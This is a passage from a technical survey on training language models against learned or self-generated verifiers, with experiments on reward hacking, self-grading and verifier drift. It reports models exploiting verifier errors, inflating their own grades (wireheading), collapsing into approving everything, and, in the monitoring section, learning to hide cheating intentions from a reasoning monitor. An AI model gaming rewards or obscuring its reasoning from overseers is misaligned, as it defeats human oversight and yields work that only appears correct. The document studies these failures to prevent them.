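The paper considers a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let G be the probability that the solver writes a correct answer, and H the probability that it writes a wrong answer the verifier accepts. The average reward is G + H. If G falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while H rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the reward rises from 0.6 to 0.9 even though the solver has got worse.

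Moya and colleagues also work out when wrong answers take up a growing share q of the accepted ones. In an idealised version of training with very small steps, this happens exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Each s is the direction in which changing the solver's weights most quickly raises the log-probability of one group of answers: correct (s_G), wrongly accepted (s_H) or rejected (s_N). The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also tend to favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so training can push the solver more strongly to exploit the verifier when it already does so more often.

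The impossibility result assumes a complete record of training, with every problem, answer, verdict, weight and gradient. Whether the accepted answers were actually correct never entered the training process, so the record looks the same if they are all correct or if some are wrong. An alarm based on this record that goes off 90% of the time when there are errors must therefore also go off 90% of the time when there are none.

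Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't show which ones. Any accepted answer could be right or wrong given the same record, and any method of guessing fails at least half the time in one of those cases. A correction based only on the record also can't guarantee a lower H without lowering G. If the correct and wrong accepted answers were swapped, the record would be the same, and the correction would suppress the correct ones.

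In practice, people know things that aren't in the record. If a verifier accepts both $75 and $80 as the price of the jacket, anyone who understands percentages can see which is wrong. A sudden switch to near-empty answers would also alarm anyone who looked at them. The theorem matters most when the wrong answers look ordinary and are hard to check. It also implies that retraining a verifier on its own verdicts can't reliably correct its mistakes, because those verdicts add no information about which answers are correct.

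Audits can supply the missing information by revealing whether particular accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues use them to make the audited errors less likely, and adjust each update so that the overall acceptance rate keeps rising at the same speed. Any reduction in H must then come with an equal gain in G. This guarantee assumes that the audits cover every wrong answer the solver might write and the verifier would accept.

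The paper tested this with Qwen2-0.5B on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were right. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the solver's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The second result is more useful, because auditing everything amounts to having an answer key. The error was also unusually easy to find and correct in this task, since every prompt offered the same shortcut.

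### Refreshing a separate verifier

True labels can also be used to retrain the verifier. If that works well enough, developers can keep the verifier separate and still correct the errors the solver finds. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, published a direct test in September 2026. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to write Python programs, with the same training settings and four different rewards:

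1. A fixed verifier, fitted to the test results of 1,600 programs written before training.
2. The same verifier, refitted every 25 steps after running the tests on 10% of the solver's recent programs.
3. The same verifier, refitted equally often on equally many programs, but with labels from a language model that judged the programs without running them.
4. The tests themselves, run on every program.

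The verifier was a simple regression on surface features of the code, chosen because it would be easy to exploit. In every run, the team also measured the real reward by running the tests. The table gives averages over the last 25 steps, and its final column gives the best real reward at any point in training.

| Source of the solver's reward | Reward the solver received | Real reward at the end | Best real reward |
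|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed verifier | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Verifier refitted on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Verifier refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Tests | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The solver trained on the fixed verifier received the highest reward from it but wrote the worst programs, most of them short and useless. Refitting the verifier on test results achieved 86% of the final real reward obtained by running every test, with about a tenth as many test runs. Refitting it on the judge's labels also helped, but much less. Those labels differed from the test results by 0.32 on average, so the verifier was learning the judge's mistakes.

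Every run ended well below its best. Even the run rewarded by the tests fell by 0.227, so something other than a bad verifier must have damaged training. The run with the fixed verifier fell by 0.554, while the run with a verifier refitted on test results fell by 0.268. Refitting seems to have prevented most of the extra loss. But Reddy M and Karmakar report only one run of each kind, with a small solver and a deliberately weak verifier, so the size of the benefit may differ for the verifiers most developers would use.

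Their planned warning signal for worsening hacking, the verifier's error on freshly tested programs, also failed. Across 15 refits, this error had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the gap between the verifier's reward and the real reward. Refitting on a regular schedule therefore seems safer than waiting for this signal.

How often training needs true labels probably depends on the verifier's error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested periodically replacing the flawed verifier with a perfect one. According to Gupta and Joshi, doing so every ten steps was enough for the milder errors, which then only delayed learning. The errors that caused collapse required a perfect verifier every second step, and the solver still kept using the trick.

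Which answers are labelled also matters, though the evidence is mixed. In Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments with small artificial programs, 300 labels on the verifier's highest-ranked programs were more useful than 3,000 labels on random ones. The advantage disappeared when a verifier had to judge real code across many different problems.

A one-off repair is also unlikely to last. *AdvJudge-Zero* trained its judges further on the tricks it had found, which prevented all eight of the collapses seen across two datasets. Another search found new tricks that fooled the repaired judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

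These results suggest that a separate verifier can stay accurate as its solver changes, provided it keeps receiving new true labels. If every answer is easy to check, the solver can be rewarded directly using the answer key, and a verifier is less useful. An updated verifier is most useful where true labels exist but take too much time or money to collect for every solution, as with long test suites or expert review.

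### When the reward depends on the reasoning

When a verifier scores the solver's reasoning, training rewards wording that the verifier scores highly, even if it describes the solver's method less accurately. This is also a problem for people who read the reasoning to find out how the solver reached its answer.

Tiwari and colleagues measured part of this effect. Training against the small Skywork verifier raised the solver's average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. When the team reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since a solver can also learn to make the kinds of false claims that a verifier tends to accept.

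A solver can also learn to leave signs of cheating out of its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one model to monitor another's reasoning on coding tasks and catch it exploiting the tests. This worked much better than monitoring only the model's actions. They then added a penalty to the reward when the monitor flagged cheating. A little of this training reduced the cheating, but with more of it the model kept cheating at a significant rate and wrote reasoning that hid its intentions.

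Refreshing the verifier with true labels doesn't solve this problem if the labels only mark whether the final answer is right, because a solution can have a correct answer and still give a misleading account of how the solver found it. *RL Tango*, PRIME and the Generative Adversarial Reasoner all reward the reasoning text, which puts pressure on the solver to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it is accurate. RISE and RL^V also train a verifier to read the reasoning but keep its verdicts out of the solver's reward. Showing the verifier only the final answer or a separate write-up also removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but it gives up the step-by-step feedback that process reward models were designed to provide.

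## How joint training goes wrong

If a model's verdict on its own solution decides that solution's reward, training can raise the reward by improving the solutions or by making the verdicts more lenient. A solver trained against a fixed verifier can exploit errors in the scores but can't change how the verifier scores solutions.

### What shared weights add to the gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that a solver gives answer y to a problem, and let v(y) be the verifier's score for that answer. The expected reward is the sum over all possible answers:

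J = Σ π(y) v(y)

The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises J fastest. If the verifier is fixed, the gradient is Σ v(y) ∇π(y), which moves probability towards answers with high scores. If the same weights produce both π and v, the product rule adds another term:

∇J = Σ v(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇v(y)

The added term raises the scores of answers the model already gives, whether right or wrong, and gives the most weight to the most common ones.

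Suppose a model gives only two answers to the jacket problem, the correct $75 and the wrong $80.

| Change | Probability of $75 | Score for $75 | Score for $80 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Better answers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Always right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| More lenient scores | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Approves everything | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

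With the original scores, a model that approves everything gets a reward of 1.00 even though half its answers are wrong, while a model that is always right gets 0.80.

From the first step, leniency also raises the reward about as fast as better answers do. A small shift towards $75 raises the reward at a rate of 0.15 per unit of log-odds, and a small shift that raises both scores raises it at a rate of 0.16. As the scores become lenient, the gap between them shrinks, so a shift towards $75 adds only 0.08 per unit in the fourth row. Once every answer scores 1, a better answer adds nothing to the reward.

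The added term drops out if GRPO trains only on the solution text, because GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number. The term returns if training also includes the verdict text, using the reward that the verdict itself set. Even without the term, every update to the solver changes the shared weights, which can alter the verdicts.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested what happens when training updates a model's grading as well as its answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each wrote an answer and then graded it from 0 to 1. In one condition, this grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded its answer, but the reward came from comparing the answer with a reference.

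The effect was strongest when the models wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Accuracy on this task was measured by overlap with the wording of a reference summary, so even a good summary can score low. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. A version that wrote no grades and trained on the outside reward reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the overconfidence was present even without a reward for high grades.

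On single-digit arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat solving and inflating as additive sources of reward, but a right answer earns nothing extra once a model gives itself the top grade. A simpler explanation is that training didn't push Mistral away from the correct answers it could already give.

### Always-yes collapse

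In May 2026, Dash, Clavier and colleagues at Cohere reported the same problem in a larger training run in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained the language model Command R7B to follow detailed instructions. Another model first turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For example, a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel" gets one question for each requirement. Command R7B wrote a response and then answered the checklist questions about it, and those answers set its reward.

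Dash and colleagues measured progress on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords. Without safeguards, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. They call this failure "always-yes collapse" because the model drifts towards approving every item in every response.

A verifier that approves everything shouldn't by itself make a model worse, because GRPO makes no update when every solution in a group gets the same reward. This helps explain why using a perfect verifier on every second step was enough to prevent collapse in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The flawed verifier had come to approve everything, so its steps had little effect. Command R7B therefore probably lost most of its accuracy before approval became universal, while its scores still varied but no longer tracked quality well. GRPO's normalisation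 can turn even tiny differences between such scores into large updates.

*Soft-SVeRL* adds three safeguards:

1. The model answers each checklist question several times, which reduces random variation in the reward.
2. It also trains as a verifier, on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. For the recent responses, it labels an item "yes" if at least 75% of its votes were "yes" and "no" if at most 37.5% were, and skips anything in between.
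3. A penalty lowers the rate of "yes" votes on responses that failed at least one item by the model's own count.

The table compares these runs with others that used a fixed verifier or a rule-based program.

| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0 | 73.9 |
| Own verdicts, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| Own verdicts, with known labels, 3 votes and a strong penalty | 100 | 74.8 |
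| The same with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6 |
| Recent responses added to verifier training, 3 votes | 100 | 76.3 |
| Recent responses added to verifier training, 8 votes | 100 | 77.0 |
| Fixed copy of the untrained model | 200 | 73.8 |
| Fixed GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4 |
| Program that checks the requirements | 200 | 87.2 |

The fixed copy of the untrained model began with the same judgement as the shared verifier, yet training against it left accuracy almost unchanged. This suggests that the shared verifier's changing verdicts caused the collapse, although the collapsed run also lasted twice as long. The best run with safeguards did better than the run with the fixed copy, so a shared verifier can be useful if it is corrected enough. Training against GPT-OSS-20B worked much better than either, but it is a larger, different model, so this result doesn't show that separate weights help.

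The safeguarded runs stopped after 100 steps, so they don't show whether the remedy would work over the 400 steps in which the other run lost 19 points. The penalty applies only if the model has failed at least one item, so a response that gets a "yes" on every item isn't penalised. The labels on recent responses can also reinforce leniency, because a confident false approval becomes a training example marked "yes". Only the examples with known labels provide outside information about what counts as correct.

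IFEval measures instruction following, and many of its requirements are easy to check one at a time. In mathematics, a verdict on a proof or a long calculation may depend on the whole argument. The incentive to approve more is the same in both settings, but a maths model could lose much more or much less than 19 points. Most maths problems used in training also have an answer key that can set the solver's reward directly.

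### Middling scores and empty programs

A model can learn to earn reward with uninformative verdicts even when the solver's reward doesn't depend on the verdict. Singh and colleagues describe two ways this can happen in V₁-PairRL, where one model writes programs and compares them in pairs.

In one failure, called the "safe bet collapse", the model rates every program near the middle of the scale. Suppose each rating earns a reward of 1 minus its distance from the true label, 0 or 1, with no cut-off. If a pair contains one correct program and the model can't tell which it is, rating both 0.5 always earns an average of 0.5. Guessing, by rating one program 1 and the other 0, earns an average of either 1 or 0, with equal chance, so its expected reward is also 0.5. A model that could pick the correct program 70% of the time would expect to earn 0.7 by rating its pick 1 and the other 0. Middling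 scores are therefore not the best strategy once the model has some skill, but until then it gains nothing on average by moving away from them.

V₁-PairRL breaks this tie by giving no reward to ratings more than 0.2 from the true label. Two ratings of 0.5 then earn nothing, while guessing still earns 0.5 on average.

The other failure is the "empty solution loop". An empty program is easy to recognise as wrong, so a model that writes only empty programs can judge them perfectly. V₁-PairRL gives solving and checking equal weight. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, so its average reward is 0.3 for solving, and its average reward for checking is 0.6, for a total of 0.9. If it wrote only empty programs, its solving reward would fall to 0 but its checking reward would rise to 1, increasing the total to 1.0.

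Requiring a correct program in every pair prevents this, because a model that writes only empty programs then gets no checking reward.

The arithmetic shows why the combined objective can favour empty programs. But ordinary policy-gradient training wouldn't credit a program for the verdict that follows it, so the loop would have to arise indirectly, through changes to the shared weights. The main text of *V₁* gives no accuracy figures for either collapse, so it is hard to judge how serious the collapses were or how much each rule helped.

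The pairing rule also means the model never trains on a pair of wrong programs, so it misses useful practice checking programs for problems where all its attempts fail. Garg and colleagues' Explanatory Verifier, by contrast, learned to reject both solutions in a pair.

### Errors that vanish from the samples

Training a verifier on the solver's current outputs exposes it to the mistakes the solver currently makes. But once the solver stops making a particular error, its new solutions contain no examples of that error. Developers then can't use those solutions to test whether the verifier still detects the error, and retraining the verifier on them may cause it to lose that ability.

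In October 2026, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, analysed this problem for verifiers that check one requirement out of several. Call the requirement F, and suppose developers test the verifier by how well its scores separate successful solutions from failed ones. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC splits into two parts:

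AUC = (1 − q) A_own + q A_cross

Here q is the share of failed solutions that meet F but have some other fault. A_own is the AUC for successes against failures that violate F, and A_cross is the AUC for successes against failures that meet it. A perfect checker of F has an A_own of 1, but its A_cross is 0.5 because it gives the same score to every solution that meets F. Its overall AUC is therefore 1 − q/2. As the solver learns to meet F, q approaches 1 and the AUC falls towards 0.5, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

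This happened on GSM8K with a verifier that checked whether the final answer was in a required box. Cieślak and Łubiński trained the solver on pairs of better and worse solutions. The share of its answers in a box rose from 42% to 98%, and the share that met every requirement rose from 30% to 65%. Among failed solutions, the share with a boxed answer rose from 16% to 96%. The verifier's measured AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, close to the fall from 0.92 to 0.52 that the formula predicts for a perfect box checker. Against failures without a box, its AUC was still 0.995.

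But a low AUC doesn't show that the verifier is fine. In another experiment, the AUC was low because an optimiser was exploiting the verifier's errors. It found engine designs that the verifier rated as almost certainly feasible, although only 1.8% of them were. Only a direct test of F can distinguish the two causes of a low AUC.

Choosing between verifiers by AUC can favour the one that is worse at checking F. Suppose verifier A checks F perfectly, while verifier B has an A_own of only 0.9 but also picks up other signs of success, which give it an A_cross of 0.7. B has the higher AUC whenever q is above one third. That ranking is reasonable if the verifier is meant to predict overall success, but misleading if developers need it to catch violations of F.

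Retraining in response to the low AUC can then do real damage. In a further experiment, language models designed programs for analysing heart recordings, and F was whether a program stayed within limits on time and memory. The original verifiers detected violations perfectly. The team retrained them on outputs from improved solvers, using three kinds of data:

- **Labels for overall success.** On the original solvers' outputs, the verifiers' AUC for detecting violations fell by 0.09 to 0.12 for small neural networks and by 0.43 to 0.48 for models built from decision trees. When the retrained verifiers chose among 16 programs, violations rose by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points.
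- **Labels for F itself.** This worked better, but one of the four combinations of solver and verifier type still lost 0.235, because the new outputs contained too few violations.
- **Labels for F, with older outputs added back.** The AUC stayed at 1.000 in all four combinations.

Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem by keeping old failures for retraining and testing. Relying on new solutions is inefficient, because when 96% of failed solutions already meet F, developers need about 2,500 failures to find 100 that violate it.

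The evidence about retraining comes from small verifiers. Cieślak and Łubiński didn't retrain a verifier built on a large language model or update one during reinforcement learning. The AUC formula also matters less for an outcome reward model, which should predict overall success, and applies more directly to step verifiers and checklist items. Any verifier trained only on recent solutions could still forget old errors, but a larger model might forget them more slowly.

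### A verifier that drifts or grows stale

In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) separated the effect of shared weights from ordinary exploitation of a fixed verifier, using models that both create and judge images. The model scored how well its image matched the prompt by how strongly it preferred the word "Yes". In one version the scoring weights stayed fixed, and in the other they changed with the generator. Training treated every score as a fixed number, so neither version had the added gradient term.

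On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, performance fell by 7.6 points with fixed scoring weights and 9.4 points with shared ones, so most of the drop came from exploiting the verifier's existing errors. Sharing weights also made the verifier worse. Its AUC for ranking 300 pairs of good and bad images, which Chen and Pan had prepared before training, fell from 0.812 to 0.630, while the fixed verifier's AUC stayed the same by design. In all five runs with shared weights, the gap between self-scores and outside scores grew more than in any of the five fixed runs.

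Sharing weights can thus damage a verifier even when training never directly rewards leniency, but it doesn't always. When the reward measured how well the model could remove noise from its image, GenEval scores barely changed with either fixed or shared weights, although the images became less varied.

As the generator changed, the correlation between the fixed verifier's scores and those of an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Some of this fall could be because the new images varied less in quality, but the drop on GenEval suggests that the verifier also became less accurate.

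Chen and Pan then tried refreshing the verifier every 2,000 steps by training it on recent images that it had labelled itself. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each refresh, but the peak fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth. This fits the proof by Moya and colleagues that the wrong answers a verifier accepts can't be identified from its own verdicts.

Outside scores helped much more. With a fixed copy of the verifier saved early in training, the GenEval score fell from 0.495 before training to 0.449. When the outside panel also scored one image in sixteen, the GenEval score rose to 0.544. The panel's scores were useful even though they are imperfect, since they come from learned models that predict human preferences.

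The basic mechanism also applies to reasoning, because any model that uses the same weights to solve and verify can change its verdicts while learning to write better solutions. The size of the effect may differ, though. The image verifier scored images without writing any reasoning first, which makes it more like RL^V than RISE, and a written critique might drift differently.

The failed refresh matters most for reasoning models that label their own training data. It is weak evidence against refreshing a verifier with true labels, which worked well in Reddy M and Karmakar's programming experiment.

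### Which designs allow which failures

The table matches each failure to the choices that make it possible and to a change that prevents or limits it.

| Failure | Design choices that allow it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts become lenient because leniency pays | The verdict sets the solver's reward, and training also updates the verdict | Reward verdicts for matching outside labels |
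| Verdicts change as a side effect of solver training | Shared weights | Score with a saved copy, or keep training the verdicts on outside labels |
| Every score is near the middle | Partial credit for uncertain ratings | Reward only ratings close to the true label |
| The solver writes empty solutions | Shared weights, with a checking reward for groups of wrong solutions | Require a correct solution in each comparison |
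| The verifier forgets old errors | Retraining only on current solutions | Keep old failures in the training data |
| The verifier grows stale | A fixed verifier supplies the reward | Add outside scores, or refresh the verifier with true labels |
| A refresh preserves old mistakes | The verifier labels its own training data | Use labels from outside the verifier |

If the verifier has its own weights, training the solver can't directly change its verdicts. But a separate verifier can still lose its ability to detect old errors, become outdated as the solver changes, or be trained on its own mistaken labels. RISE and RL^V use the same weights for the solver and verifier, so training the solver can disturb the verdicts, but both methods use the answer key to correct them throughout training.

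PRIME updates its verifier only on the current solver's outputs, and TCS gradually discards older programs, so both verifiers could lose the ability to catch old errors. This may do little harm while the solver avoids those errors, but it becomes a problem if the errors return or if developers use the verifier with another solver. The alternating version of *DeepSeekMath* reduces this risk somewhat by mixing in 10% older data. Kirchner and colleagues' game reduces it more, because its verifier trains on solutions from every earlier round.

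DCRL can drift because it regularly copies the solver's weights into the verifier that sets the reward. It still beat a static verifier on all ten of its benchmarks, so a design can be prone to drift without much harm to the results of a particular run. Self-rewarding models without an answer key are the most exposed, because their solver and verifier share weights and they set their own rewards and label their own training data.

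## Joint training without a reliable answer key

Most of the methods described so far train the solver, the verifier or both by checking final answers against an answer key. This doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to check, or for the many questions with no known answer. Debate training avoided the need for a key by using a fixed judge. To get labels for training the verifier as well, developers can pay experts to grade examples or use the models' own labels, which is much cheaper but may only reinforce the models' existing mistakes.

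### A verifier trained on graded proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek released a model that writes and checks proofs in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that models trained only on final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds, and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof gets 0. For the first training data, a model wrote proofs for problems from a collection of 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs by the same rules. If a mathematician gives a proof the score s and the verifier gives it s′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided its output follows the required format.

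This reward, like that of *RL Tango*'s verifier, doesn't depend on whether the reported faults are real. Shao and colleagues therefore added a second check, called meta-verification. Experts rated the verifier's critiques on whether the faults existed and justified the score, and a meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings. The verifier then trained further with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score based on an invented fault could receive no reward.

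The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But these ratings came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the reward, so some of the increase could be reward hacking.

The solver writes a proof and then assesses it in the same format as the verifier. If the format is right, its reward is

0.76s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × r,

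where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the solver's own score, and r is the meta-verification rating of the solver's assessment. The table shows the reward when r is 1.

| Verifier's score | Solver's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A solver that can't prove a theorem therefore does better by admitting it. But if the solver reports a flaw that the verifier misses, it gets 0.76 instead of 1. The solver learns to predict the verifier's judgement, so its assessments are honest only when the verifier is right.

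A lenient self-assessment can't raise the proof's score, because that score comes from a separate verifier. This avoids the incentive for leniency that shared weights create when a model's own verdict sets its reward. The two models are still closely related, because in each round the verifier trains first and the solver starts from its weights. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that can both write and verify proofs, and the final model can also do both.

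### Labels from repeated checking

As the solver improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to grade its proofs. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the work:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a new proof.
2. Each critique that reports a fault goes through meta-verification several times, and counts as valid if a majority of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid critiques agree on the lowest score given, the proof receives that score.
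4. If no critique contains a confirmed fault, the proof receives 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

Repeated checking can find errors that a single check would usually miss. If the verifier detects a particular flaw only 10% of the time, 64 independent critiques have about a 0.1% chance of all missing it. Training on the resulting label can then help the verifier detect such flaws more reliably. But if the verifier can't detect a type of flaw at all, more attempts don't help, and the flawed proof enters the training data with a score of 1.

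People and models supplied different parts of the training signal:

| Judgement | Source |
|---|---|
| Scores for the first proofs | Experts |
| Ratings used to train the meta-verifier | Experts |
| Scores for new proofs in earlier rounds | Experts, helped by the verifier's critiques |
| Scores for new proofs in the last two rounds | Models |
| The solver's rewards | Models |

Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no rate of agreement.

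For the hardest contest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, producing up to 512 new proofs per round, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. In results from November 2025, the model reached gold-medal level on both the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved five of six problems, and the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

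The experts' grades are good evidence that the solver learned to write correct proofs rather than just proofs its verifier scores highly. The paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier scored the proofs and the solver had trained against it. The contest results also can't show how much joint training contributed, because Shao and colleagues don't report a run with a fixed verifier, and a search of this size could improve the results of any capable model.

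### When the majority is wrong

Without any graded examples, the most common substitute for an answer key is a majority vote. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, uses this vote instead of a learned verifier. The solver writes many solutions to a problem, and TTRL rewards every solution that ends in the most common answer.

*Label-free steering* (2026) gives a bound on how often the vote fails. Suppose there are K possible answers, and the correct one is more likely than any other by a margin of at least Δ. With G independent solutions, the chance that the vote picks a wrong answer is at most

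(K − 1) × exp(−GΔ² / 2).

Suppose the correct price of a jacket is $75, and the solver answers $75 60% of the time and $80 the other 40%. The chance that a majority vote picks $80 is then at most about 28% with 64 independent solutions and 0.6% with 256. But if the solver answers $80 60% of the time, sampling more solutions makes the vote more likely to be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this bias from ordinary sampling error and notes that systematic label errors may not shrink with more data.

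Rewarding solutions that match the most common answer does little damage at first, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose that on a hard problem 20% of solutions give the same wrong answer, 5% give the correct one, and the other 75% give a variety of wrong answers. That 75% correctly receives a reward of zero, so three quarters of the rewards are right. Training then makes the rewarded answer more common, and once 90% of solutions give it, at most 10% of the rewards are right.

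GRPO can speed this up because its normalisation gives rare rewarded solutions a larger advantage, as it did with the rare false positive described earlier. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore gives no positive reward unless one answer clearly leads. This helps when votes are scattered, but not when the solver is confidently wrong.

In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this feedback loop the "consensus trap". When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with TTRL, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, and the majority answer stayed right on only about 70% of problems. Longer training runs can have worse results. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes an earlier method, SRT, whose solver improved and then collapsed. Removing problems with weak agreement only delayed the collapse.

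### Checking the majority answer

CoVerRL, published in March 2026, has one model check the majority answer before training on it:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer as a provisional label.
2. Acting as verifier, it checks up to 8 of the solutions that give this answer. If at most half of the verdicts approve, the method drops the problem.
3. For the remaining problems, the verifier earns a reward for approving the solutions with the majority answer. It also judges a solution with the least common answer an equal number of times, and earns a reward for rejecting it.
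4. Whenever the verifier rejects a solution, the model writes six revisions, which earn a reward if they match the majority answer.

The verifier never earns a reward for rejecting a majority answer, so it has to learn to do that from other problems. Suppose the "changes cancel" argument is rare on some percentage problems and leads to uncommon answers there. If the verifier learns to reject the argument on those problems, it may also reject it on the jacket problem, where the argument leads to the majority answer. If the solver makes the mistake on all such problems, the training labels teach the verifier to approve it.

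The table gives average percentage accuracy on three maths benchmarks and the GPQA science questions. In the last column, the model checks its first answer and revises it if the check fails.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4 | 33.1 | 36.9 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.8 |

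Revision didn't improve the TTRL models. After revision, CoVerRL's lead was 5.7, 5.9 and 4.7 points.

The next table gives the accuracy of the models' verdicts before and after training. "Constant verdict" is the accuracy the trained model would get by approving everything or rejecting everything, whichever is higher, assuming it judges its own first attempts.

| Model | MATH: before | MATH: after | MATH: constant verdict | AIME 2024: before | AIME 2024: after | AIME 2024: constant verdict |
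|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 55.8 | 81.2 | 69.0 | 11.7 | 48.9 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.0 | 77.2 | 55.9 | 55.8 | 75.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 86.5 | 76.8 | 12.9 | 58.8 | 85.4 |

The trained verifiers did clearly better on MATH than always giving the same verdict, but they did much worse on AIME because they still approved many wrong answers to hard problems. During training, the share of incorrect solutions that the 1.7-billion-parameter verifier rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected about 5% of correct ones. A filter like this is useful but lets many errors through. If the majority answer is right on 70 of 100 problems, removing half of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones leaves a set of labels that is about 82% correct.

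The filter also explains only part of CoVerRL's advantage. When Pan, Yan and colleagues removed the filter from the 1.7-billion-parameter run, average accuracy after revision was 36.8%, still above TTRL's 33.0%. With a frozen verifier, accuracy was 33.5%, so training the model to judge and revise its work seems to matter more than filtering.

CoVerRL also used a looser limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. With the usual limit, its average was about 34.7%, less than 2 points above TTRL. TTRL collapsed with the looser limit, so one benefit of CoVerRL may be that it allows more aggressive training.

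CoVerRL trains its verifier on equal numbers of target approvals and rejections to keep it from always giving the same verdict, a problem *RL Tango* also had to correct. Pan, Yan and colleagues tested PAG, a different verify-and-revise method, with majority-vote labels and no balancing. The Llama verifier soon rejected almost every solution, right or wrong. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero, and the accuracy of first attempts collapsed too. The researchers attribute this to the unbalanced examples, but PAG also used PPO instead of GRPO, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

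### Using the verifier only when votes are split

TTRL-CoCoV, published in June 2026, also has one model play both roles. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found that checking improved on majority voting mainly when the votes were spread out. Their method therefore depends on the share of solutions that give the most common answer:

- **At least 60%.** The majority answer becomes the label for training both solver and verifier.
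- **From 40% to 60%.** The majority answer trains only the solver.
- **Below 40%.** The verifier checks up to five leading answers eight times each. The label is the most common answer that passes more than half of its checks. If none does, the method skips the problem.

The verifier puts the proposed answer back into the problem and looks for a contradiction, without reading the solver's reasoning. For an equation, this can be an independent check that is easier than finding the solution. Checking the jacket problem this way would mostly mean calculating the price again, with the same chance of treating the two percentages as cancelling out.

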